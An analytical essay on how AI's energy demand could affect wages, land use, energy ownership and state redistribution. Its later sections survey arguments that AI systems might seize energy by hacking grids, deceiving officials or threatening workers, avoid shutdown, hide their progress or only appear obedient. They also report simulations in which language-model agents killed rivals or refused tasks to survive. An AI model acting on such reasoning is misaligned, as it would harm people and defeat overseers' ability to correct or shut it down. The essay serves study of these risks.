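When energy prices rise, AI becomes more expensive to run, so the wages of people who compete with it rise too. Cheaper AI lowers those wages. But higher energy prices also reduce how much energy the wages can buy. When energy is nearly the whole cost of AI, an hour's pay buys only about as much energy as the AI would use to do the same work.

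At that point, someone who worked 2,000 hours a year could buy 8,500 kWh. That is less than half of what the average person now uses for all purposes, but almost ten times the energy in a year's food. If AI needed only a tenth of the energy, a year's pay would buy 850 kWh, slightly less than a year's food contains. If AI ran on 20 watts, as a brain does, a year's pay would buy 40 kWh, or about 17 days' worth of food energy. More energy-efficient AI would therefore make people who live on wages worse off, unless it also made energy and food much cheaper.

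The $3.34 is very uncertain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing would put it between 3 cents and $334. Physical work would also need a robot, which would add $2.28 an hour over five years of continuous use. This assumes the robot costs $100,000, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for an industrial one. The formula applies only to work that machines can already do as well as people, which is why most wages today are far higher.

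Falling AI costs could matter more than any plausible change in energy prices. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a cost of $3.34 would fall to 26 cents in a year. But the figure comes from benchmarks in maths, science and games, and the cost of doing a whole job may fall more slowly.

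### How much energy it would take to replace labour

Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income would approach zero, because he assumes that compute grows without limit while the number of people doesn't. Energy limits how quickly this could happen. If the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers each work 2,000 hours a year, about 820 million machines running day and night could match their hours. With the hardware described above, those machines would draw about 3.5 terawatts, nearly as much as all the world's power stations now produce.

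Labour's share would fall to 1% only if there were about 99 times as many machines, which would draw almost 350 terawatts. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit on chip efficiency is 207 times that of an H100. Chips at that limit would cut the power needed to 1.7 terawatts, or about half of today's electricity output. Scarce energy would therefore delay the fall in labour's share, but efficient chips could still bring it about.

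The chips in production could run enough agents to matter, but not enough to replace everyone. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running leading models at once, or billions running efficient open models. The estimate for leading models is 4% to 21% of the 820 million machines, and today's agents can't do most jobs from start to finish.

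Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than before AGI. A group of them could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much outside the zone. He accepts that the argument fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would compete with the AGI economy for them. For example, a farmer in the zone would pay the same price for land and diesel as a company that could earn far more from them.

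Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) press this objection in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They say his result would hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, because performance per dollar has been improving more slowly.

Restrepo also argues that even if land and energy stayed scarce, the total of wages and income from those resources would still rise. That protects people as a whole because they own the land and the power stations, but it doesn't protect someone who owns neither.

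### Solar panels on farmland

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and just over 8 billion people, or roughly 0.2 hectares (2,000 square metres) per person. Solar panels in a sunny place average about 40 watts per square metre, so a solar farm with panels over a quarter of its ground yields about 10 watts per square metre of land. Cloudy regions yield less and tightly packed panels in a desert yield more, so 10 is a reasonable round figure.

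One person's share of cropland could therefore supply 20 kilowatts of electricity on average, about 200 times the 100 watts a person gets from food. That would run the computing for almost five of the machines described above, day and night. At $0.10 per kWh, the electricity would sell for about $17,500 a year, while wheat from the same land would probably bring in a few hundred dollars.

On those figures, solar developers can already outbid wheat farmers in many places. Crops survive because the world needs so little land for power. Solar farms could generate as much electricity as the world uses today on about 360,000 square kilometres, just over 2% of the area of cropland. AI's electricity use would have to double about 13 times from its 2025 level before it needed as much land as all the world's crops. At the growth rate the IEA projects to 2030, that would take about 40 years.

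Even then, powering AI wouldn't require farmland. Deserts cover more land than crops do, get more sun and have few other uses. Developers could also put panels on roofs or at sea. Electricity might replace some farming. If factories could turn 5% of the electricity into food energy, for example by feeding microbes, the 20 kilowatts would feed ten people instead of one.

The comparison also leaves out ownership and law. Farmers own much of the land and would have to agree to sell or lease it. Governments can protect farmland through planning rules, and they have strong reasons to prevent food shortages. But protection sometimes fails. Smith mentions the famine in India in the late 1800s. Food shortages there are thought to have been worse because land that could have fed local people was used to grow cash crops for distant buyers who could pay more.

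### Who owns the energy

When energy becomes dearer, the extra money goes to whoever sells it. For a household that owns part of the supply, the effect is:

**yearly gain = (energy owned − energy used) × rise in price**

Suppose the price of electricity rises from $0.10 to $0.30 per kWh and a household uses 10,000 kWh a year. If it owns no shares in power stations, it loses $2,000 a year. If its shares entitle it to the income from 10,000 kWh, it breaks even, and if they entitle it to the income from 15,000 kWh, it gains $1,000. Higher energy prices therefore make a household poorer if its shares cover less energy than it uses, even when total income rises.

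Shares in AI companies are a less reliable protection. They should do well if AI becomes so valuable that it drives up energy prices. But if a shortage of gas or turbines raised prices instead, AI companies would pay more for power and their profits could fall.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, partly because people also earn income from investments. They wrote this for the blog of their company, Mechanize, whose goal is to automate all work. Many people have no investments, so whether they would be better off depends on what governments do.

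Governments can tax AI and share out the money. A worldwide tax of $0.10 per kWh on AI-focused data centres would have raised about $15.5 billion in 2025, less than $2 per person. If AI used as much electricity as the whole world does now, the same tax would raise about $3.2 trillion, or $390 per person each year. Revenue would be highest when people most needed the money, though the tax would also discourage some of the electricity use being taxed.

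Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income from AI's gains, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing the income from it. Either would be a large change because, as the economist Anton Korinek notes in *The economics of transformative AI*, the present tax system is designed for people who earn money by working. Countries without data centres or AI companies would have little to tax but would pay the same world price for fuel and food. Smith prefers to limit data centres' energy use, which would help those countries if it kept world prices down.

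### States and firms that no longer need people

Redistribution works only if governments keep choosing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments might stop, even if no AI system plans to take power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could remove that need.

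In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. In the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become too expensive for many people even as the economy keeps growing.

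A government could intervene, but its interests would have changed too. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies would lose little revenue if its people were badly educated or unhappy. If it also used AI for policing and defence, it would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

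They add that redistribution could make people more vulnerable, because the state could threaten to stop the payments, and people living on them would have no wages to fall back on. The government would also no longer depend on those people's taxes.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict and collective action. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and a society heading for disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise in response to what they think is coming, perhaps well before AI is advanced enough to replace them.

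The disputes over data centres support Jedlička's view. Voters objected to the centres while AI's share of electricity was still small, and elected officials delayed large projects in response. But those voters also work and pay taxes, so their success doesn't show what would happen once the state no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make opposition harder.

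Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. The comparison is imperfect because today's workers expect to retire and so have their own reasons to defend pensions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where a state gets its money. A country whose institutions are already weak would be at much greater risk.

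### Data that could test the models

Each forecast depends on assumptions that researchers could check as AI spreads.

| Model | Assumption that matters most | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Chips stay scarce for reasons other than energy | Electricity's share of the cost of running AI |
| Barnett | Land and energy are hard to replace, and innovation eventually slows | Share of income that goes to owners of land and energy |
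| Restrepo | Machines can do all work, and compute keeps growing | Cost of the compute for a finished job, compared with pay for the same job |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Public services and household protections where taxes on wages shrink |

For now, electricity is a small share of AI costs, which supports Smith's argument. If it rose above half of those costs, extra energy would translate almost directly into more AI, and his comparison with horses would become much more worrying.

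Researchers should test Restrepo's model first in jobs that AI already does well. If pay in those jobs falls towards the cost of compute, the model's prediction holds. If pay stays far higher, something else is protecting workers, such as customers who prefer to deal with a person. Companies may also be slow to automate because it costs too much. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision that found people would stay cheaper for decades in many tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI reports that the cost of AI performance is falling much faster, by 13-fold a year, so researchers need cost figures for whole jobs.

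Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the hardest to test, because no state has yet stopped needing its people. Places that rely heavily on data centres for tax revenue offer an early indication. Loudoun County in Virginia is one, and its board still voted to pause new applications when residents objected. Researchers could follow such places for years to see whether officials become less willing to refuse new data centres as the revenue grows.

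## Arguments that AI systems would take energy by force

An AI system could also take energy without paying for it, for example by hacking a grid operator, deceiving officials or threatening the people who run power stations. The argument for expecting this is older than the boom in data centres. It has three premises:

1. A capable AI system pursues goals, and more energy would help it achieve them.
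2. People use or control energy that the system could use instead.
3. Taking that energy costs the system less than buying it or finding it elsewhere.

If all three are true, the system has a reason to take energy from people even if it is not hostile to them. The second premise is the least controversial. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW) for all purposes, around 1,100 times the average draw of AI-focused data centres in 2025. An AI system that took all of it could double its power use ten times from that level without building any power stations.

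### Energy as a means to other goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would have "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. His *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that such systems will try to make "every joule of energy" count and will keep shifting resources to wherever a little more does the most good. By that reasoning, an AI system would try to seize power stations only if putting the same effort into better chips or software would achieve less.

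The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anyone who might stop it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists free energy, the energy available to do work, among the resources that could serve almost any goal.

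Bostrom's thesis claims both that resources would be useful to have and that an agent would try to get them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, treat these claims separately. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent has to give up other things to pursue resources and may fail to get them. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values his time more.

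### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle part of the question mathematically using Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions to earn as much reward as possible.

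Suppose a robot comes to a fork. If it goes left, its operators switch it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle in a warehouse, a mine or a power station. The robot maximizes its long-run average reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, so going right is optimal in the other 18. If the right-hand path led to 99 places instead of three, going right would be optimal for 99% of the assignments.

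The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a goal makes the path with fewer options the better choice, exchanging the rewards of that path's states with those of matching states on the other path produces a goal that makes the other path better. Each goal that favours the path with fewer options can therefore be paired with a goal that favours the path with more, so at least as many goals favour the path with more options.

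Turner and colleagues prove that this holds however much the agent discounts the future, but only where one path contains an exact copy of the other's options. For agents that maximise average reward, a weaker condition is enough, and they conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. They only conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would leave other agents with less of it.

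In these theorems, "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose goals deliberately. The proofs also assume that the agent behaves optimally and can see the whole state of its world, which real AI systems rarely do. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimal behaviour and extends the results to any way of making decisions that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

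Even within the theory, extra options soon add little power. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among k permanent states has a power of k ÷ (k + 1). A second option raises this from 0.50 to 0.67, while a hundredth adds only about 0.0001. An agent that already had plenty of options would gain little by fighting for another, unless its particular goal required it.

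### Goals that need only so much energy

Many goals aren't easier to achieve with large amounts of energy. Gallow gives the example of an AI system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the delivery.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and raising the goal's probability is one candidate. Even if more energy always raises that probability a little, for example by paying for a spare delivery van, the gain may not be worth the risk. Suppose an AI system has a 99.9% chance of achieving its goal and could raise this to 99.99% by seizing a power station. If people catch it, they will switch it off and it will fail. Seizing the power station is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is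 below about 0.09%.

The calculation is very different for a goal with no limit, such as computing as many digits of pi as possible. If the system values energy in proportion to the amount and could get 1,000 times as much, it should try whenever its chance of success is better than one in 1,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that giving AI systems modest goals would protect people for long. He argues that if a system escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can solve hard problems, and training for that rewards persistence. He adds that a lazy system might build a more energetic one to do its work. This commercial pressure is real, but companies also lose customers and face lawsuits when their products ignore limits,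 so they have reasons to train for restraint as well as persistence.

Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. He assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out, independently of the others. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, he finds that the agent is biased towards actions with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

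The bias towards choices shows up in a game that offers one of five prizes each day and ends when the player takes one. The first day's prize is the player's favourite only one time in five, so the player will probably wait. But the option that leaves more choices isn't always the safer one. Gallow imagines a game of Russian roulette in which survivors may play again, while those who refuse are certain to live but get no further choices. An agent with random desires could well choose to play.

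Gallow and Turner reach different conclusions partly because they describe goals differently. In Turner's models, a state is worth the same however the agent reaches it. Gallow's agent can also care about how it gets there, so an agent that likes calculating pi may dislike stopping to take over a power station. But random desires are a poor model of real AI systems. Companies train AI to run businesses and do research, where more computing usually helps, so resources should matter more to these systems than to Gallow's agent.

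Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system would resist having its goals changed. Gallow thinks it often would, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, operators might find it easier to correct a system that had started seeking too much energy.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a further objection, that an AI system might want power but not strongly enough to destroy humanity for it. They are sympathetic to this objection and note that nation-states also seek power without wiping out every competitor, and may care at least a little about people in other countries. The comparison is less reassuring about conflict over energy, since states have often fought over resources without wanting to exterminate anyone.

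### Whether sparing people would be cheap

Some people expect superintelligent AI to leave humanity alone because space contains far more energy than people use. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, and people use about one part in 8,500 of that.

| What an AI system would leave for people | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 170,000 TW | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
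| Humanity's present energy use | 20 TW | 1 part in 19 trillion |
| Food energy for eight billion people | 0.8 TW | 1 part in 475 trillion |

The first row is a realistic estimate of the energy an AI system would give up by leaving the planet as it is. If an AI system surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and blocked the Earth's light, 20 TW wouldn't keep the planet from freezing. People would have to live in heated shelters and grow food under lamps.

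In 2024 Yudkowsky replied that an AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight merely because it would lose little by doing so. Earth's share of the Sun's output is equivalent to $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, yet Arnault won't give $77 to any stranger who asks. Yudkowsky also argued that people couldn't count on buying the sunlight, because they would have to offer the AI something worth more to it than what it could do with the sunlight, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they could.

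Yudkowsky accepts that a system that cared about people could easily spare the resources to keep them alive, but he argues that the size of the solar system doesn't make it care. The dispute is therefore about how likely a powerful AI system is to care even slightly.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had made a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He writes that an indifferent AI could use the Earth as well as the Sun, and could burn living things for fuel. Citing the figure from memory, he says a square metre of the biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. He also thinks the AI would want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence.

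Soares's figure is roughly right for land, but the total energy in living things is small compared with the energy in sunlight. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or around 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, burning all of it would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. The Earth receives that much sunlight in about 32 hours. An AI system that needed energy quickly might still have reason to burn living things, but once it had enough solar panels, it could collect as much energy within two days.

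Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this kind of objection in a reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI system's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, he argued, an AI system with even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would spare them. Humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on protecting nature or helping aliens. Christiano thinks AI systems could easily pick up such weak preferences, because minds form preferences in messy ways.

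A weak preference could also work against people. Christiano mentions that an AI system might dislike humans, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Another commenter estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by AI with the wrong goals would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. These are personal judgements that no existing data could confirm.

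Soares replied that an AI system might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but that it might then replace people with versions it liked better, which he would count as killing them. He was also less worried than Christiano about long fights over resources, because he expected a single system to gain a decisive lead quickly.

Christiano's strongest point is that an AI system would give up very little energy by sparing people, but this applies only to a system that can already gather energy far beyond the Earth. A system that uses 18 GW would increase its supply about a thousandfold by taking the 20 TW that people use. One that already uses 20 TW would double its supply, and the gain would be negligible only for one that uses a large part of the Sun's output. An AI system confined to the Earth could also kill people without taking any of their energy, if its waste heat made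 the planet too hot. Christiano thinks rapid industrialisation is a more plausible danger than a shell of collectors around the Sun.

### The cost of taking power today

Stealing electricity would save an AI system little at present, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. The system would also risk losing the chips and buildings that make up most of the rest. It would have more reason to steal if chips became cheap and electricity became most of the cost, or if nobody would sell it power.

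A stolen power station would also need people to run it. Gas plants need fuel deliveries and spare parts, solar farms need repairs, and somebody has to replace failed chips and cooling pumps. New turbines and transformers take years to arrive, even when manufacturers are willing to supply them. An AI system that drove those workers away could use the existing equipment until it wore out, but couldn't replace it.

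Partial automation wouldn't end this dependence. Suppose keeping data centres supplied takes 1,000 different kinds of work, from mining copper to making the machines that make chips. If robots could do 990 of them, an AI system would still need people for the other ten. It could stockpile some parts but would eventually have to replace them.

An AI system could depend on people without having their consent, however. It might pay workers who didn't know who employed them, or persuade a government to protect it. Christiano warns that AI systems too weak to defeat humanity might still kill many people by carrying out threats meant to make the rest give in. But workers under threat can sabotage equipment, and it is much easier to order them to maintain a grid than to check that they have done it well.

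### Why two sides might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be an agreement that leaves both better off than fighting would. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states still fight, and his answer can also apply to conflict between people and AI systems.

Suppose that people and an AI system both want 100 GW of generating capacity. The system would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10 GW. If p is 30%, fighting is worth 30 − 10 = 20 GW to the system and 70 − 10 = 60 GW to people. Any agreement that gives the system between 20 and 40 GW is therefore better for both. In general, with E for the energy at stake:

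**smallest acceptable share for the AI = p × E − the AI's cost of fighting**

**largest share people would give up = p × E + people's cost of fighting**

The smallest share of energy an AI system would accept instead of fighting is always less than the largest share people would give up to avoid a fight, if both sides agree on the system's chance of winning and fighting would cause any losses. A system that depended on people would lose more by fighting them, so it would accept a smaller share. If it would lose 40 GW in a fight instead of 10, its expected losses from attacking would exceed its expected gains.

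Fearon identified three reasons why such bargains fail. The first is that each side may have private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose the AI system has found a secret flaw in the grid's software and knows its chance of winning is 60%. It wants at least 50 GW, but people still think its chance is 30% and offer no more than 40 GW. Telling them its real chance doesn't help, because a weak system would make the same claim. Showing them the flaw would prove the claim, but it would also let them repair the flaw.

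A second reason is that neither side can commit to keeping an agreement when the balance of power changes. Suppose the system accepts 30 GW today, but people expect robots to raise its chance of winning to 80% within a few years. It could then demand at least 70 GW, leaving people with no more than 30. Shutting it down now is worth 60 GW to people, so they have reason to act early even though a fight would waste resources. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to hide its progress or strike first. People can't easily commit to never retraining or replacing the system, either.

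Fearon's third reason for war is that some things can't be divided. He considered it the least important of the three, and it matters even less for electricity, which two sides can share by the watt, but control of the switch that could turn the AI system off is much harder to share.

### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law to make peaceful trade more attractive. Under present law, an AI system owns nothing and its developer may delete it at any time, so even a system that would prefer peace may expect to lose everything by cooperating. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A system that wanted more energy could then earn money to buy it, and a supplier who broke the agreement would owe compensation.

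The proposal depends on repeated dealings. Let g be the AI system's yearly gain from trade, d the chance that the relationship lasts another year, and G the one-time value of taking everything it can. Trade is worth more than theft if:

**g ÷ (1 − d) > G**

If trade brings an AI system $1 million a year and theft would bring $8 million once, the system can expect to earn at least as much from trade only if the trading relationship has at least an 87.5% chance of lasting each further year. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months has little reason to choose trade over theft, unless it cares about what happens to its successors. Rights to property and contracts would therefore discourage theft more effectively if AI systems could also expect to keep what they own.

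Courts would enforce these contracts only while people, or AI systems that respected the law, had the power to do so. The proposal is therefore most useful while both sides still need each other. It might also worsen another kind of conflict, because an AI system that can own money can legally outbid households for electricity.

### Competition among AI systems

Several AI systems with different goals might restrain each other. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that one system might protect people to stop a rival from gaining too much by eliminating them. Wu also expects energy use to slow down any system that gets ahead. The version of the Go program AlphaGo that he describes used about 164 kilowatts, over 8,000 times as much as a human player's brain, though modern chips have made this 2016 comparison out of date. High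 energy use also slows a leading system only if its rivals use less energy or have more to spare.

Christiano thinks rivalry between AI systems is the most likely reason an AI takeover would end in human extinction. Taking people's resources a few days sooner would barely change the total energy AI systems have, but it could decide which of them wins a war. A system that would normally leave people alone might take their power stations to keep a rival from getting them. People could suffer even if no AI system wanted their energy, because homes share a grid with the data centres that rivals would attack.

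Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would also change which AI systems exist. Natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. Companies and armies copy the AI systems that serve them best against competitors, so Hendrycks expects selfish and deceptive systems to spread even if most developers would prefer others.

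Suppose one AI system expands its energy supply by 30% a year, while another leaves a fifth of its growth to people and expands by 24%. If they start equal, the first will have nearly 11 times as much energy as the second after 50 years. The greedier system would then hold most of their combined energy, even though neither had become greedier.

However, selection works against generosity only in proportion to the growth given up. If the second system gave up one part in a billion of its growth, the first would need about three billion years to become twice as large as the second. Competition is therefore dangerous while people hold a substantial share of the available energy, but it would hardly matter if AI systems had a whole star's energy to use.

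The traits that selection favors also depend on who does the selecting. Farmers bred dogs and cattle to be tame, and customers and developers can drop AI systems that disobey them. This control is imperfect, because a system that only appears obedient may pass the same tests as one that is obedient. Human control would be much weaker if AI systems designed and chose their own successors.

### How scarcity works for and against people

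When energy is scarce, power stations and the land around them are worth more, so an AI system has more to gain by taking them. People also have less to offer it in a bargain, because they need some of that energy to stay alive. But scarcity limits how many AI systems there are and how much they can do. The hardware in the earlier wage calculation uses 4.25 kilowatts to do the work of one human brain. A stolen gigawatt would run about 235,000 such machines, while the world has 3.6 billion human workers.

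More efficient hardware would weaken that limit. If each machine ran on 20 watts, as a brain does, the same gigawatt would run 50 million of them. A system with modest goals might then not need to take anyone's electricity. But a system that planned to fight could run a million machines on 20 megawatts, which is much easier to hide or to generate off the grid.

Abundant energy reduces AI systems' motive to steal it from people, but also their need for human cooperation. The danger would probably be greatest if AI systems could run mines, grids and factories without people before they could get much energy from beyond the Earth. People would have lost most of their bargaining power, but their energy supplies would still be worth taking.

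## Simulations and incidents with AI agents

The argument that AI systems would seek energy whatever their goals (instrumental convergence) is mostly about future systems, but researchers can test part of it now by putting language models in simulated worlds where energy runs short. Each agent in these tests is a language model that repeatedly reads a description of its situation and replies with an action.

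### A world where agents can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses one unit of energy per step if it stays still and two if it moves. It gains 50 units when it reaches an energy source and dies if it runs out. Agents can also give energy to others, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no goal, but told them in the prompt that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it.

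In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to when energy was plentiful, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The agents could not share or attack in that run. When both were allowed, in a run of 1,000 steps with at most 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents rarely shared.

To test scarcity, researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. In a second version, they added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the other side of a lethal poison zone.

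| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

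(The sharing figures are for the version without the game sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text contradicts its own table, which is the source of the figures here.)

Five of the eight models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami attribute attack rates above 80% to "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, and the newer GPT-4.1 never attacked. They don't state the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the spread of the sharing figures also fits six trials for each model and prompt. With six trials, a model that attacked 39% of the time would still show no attacks about one time in 20. GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one could also be due to chance, since a difference that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the game sentence had no effect.

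The poison test is also hard to interpret. When the path was safe, seven of the models always obeyed and GPT-4o-mini obeyed half the time. With poison in the way, four models obeyed in only a third of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that these models put survival before the task. But an agent that expects to die on the way may refuse because it thinks it can't deliver the treasure.

### Sharing a supply that regrows

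Agents can also run out of energy without fighting, if each takes slightly too much from a shared supply. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If they catch 60, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for a third catch of 60.

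GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested. Its agents kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs, including runs of two similar scenarios about grazing and pollution. Most of the smaller models exhausted it almost immediately.

The failures seem to have come more from poor planning than from greed. When models chose a catch by themselves, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and those that did better on this test also lasted longer in the simulation. Telling agents what would happen if everyone took more than a stated amount lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues took this as support for the moral principle of asking "what if everybody does that?" Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the work and found that most of the benefit came from the number in the prompt.

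Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, used newer models and replaced the fish with electricity. Each of four agents has spare electricity by day and needs more at night, when it can draw on a shared reserve. The reserve regrows according to:

**regrowth per round = r × S × (1 − S ÷ K)**

The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full, at a rate of r × K ÷ 4, where K is its capacity and r is its rate of renewal. In the harshest setting, K starts at 60 kWh and r is 0.611, so the reserve can replace at most 9.17 kWh a round, while the agents need 11 kWh from it. They could avoid this shortfall by using 1.83 kWh less between them, under 5% of their total night-time demand.

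Agents running GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover their needs. In the harshest setting, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested agents would have preserved it if they had given enough weight to the future. Each agent was asked to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity, but was not asked to cooperate. An agent that ran short could still get power from the grid, so none risked being switched off.

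### Expelling members to save the rest

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) simulates a fishery with five agents. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, and one that can't meet this need leaves the game for good. The agents can propose and vote on the laws they live under. Rehm ran the simulation five times with each of eight models.

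When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75% of runs where agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% of runs where they couldn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, nobody starved in 2.5% of runs with lawmaking and 0% without it. Agents often proposed expelling a member, but they rarely passed such a law when they could see who would be expelled.

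Starting with 100 extra units in a common treasury largely removed the conflict. Agents almost never proposed expulsions, and all five survived in ten of 40 runs. Extended reasoning produced about as many successes, 11 of 40, but all of them involved removing members.

Moderate pressure can increase cooperation. In the survival world of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), trade peaked at 29 under moderate pressure, compared with 11 or 12 under low pressure. Extreme pressure ended all social behaviour within 5 to 12 turns.

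### Stronger models and communication

In 2024, stronger models clearly managed shared resources better, but later results are mixed. More reasoning effort reduced the average shortfall in the electricity reserve from 46% to 10% for Gemini, but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite other experiments in which better reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation. A capable model can work out how to exclude others from a supply as well as how to preserve it.

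Communication helps when there is enough to share. In GovSim, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource 22% more than those that could, because they couldn't agree on limits. Rehm's agents could talk in every run, but this didn't save them under severe scarcity. The electricity experiment allowed no communication, so it can't show whether talking would have saved the reserve.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

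In most of these simulations, an agent can think for as long as it likes at no cost. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charge agents for every token they generate:

**energy cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size)**

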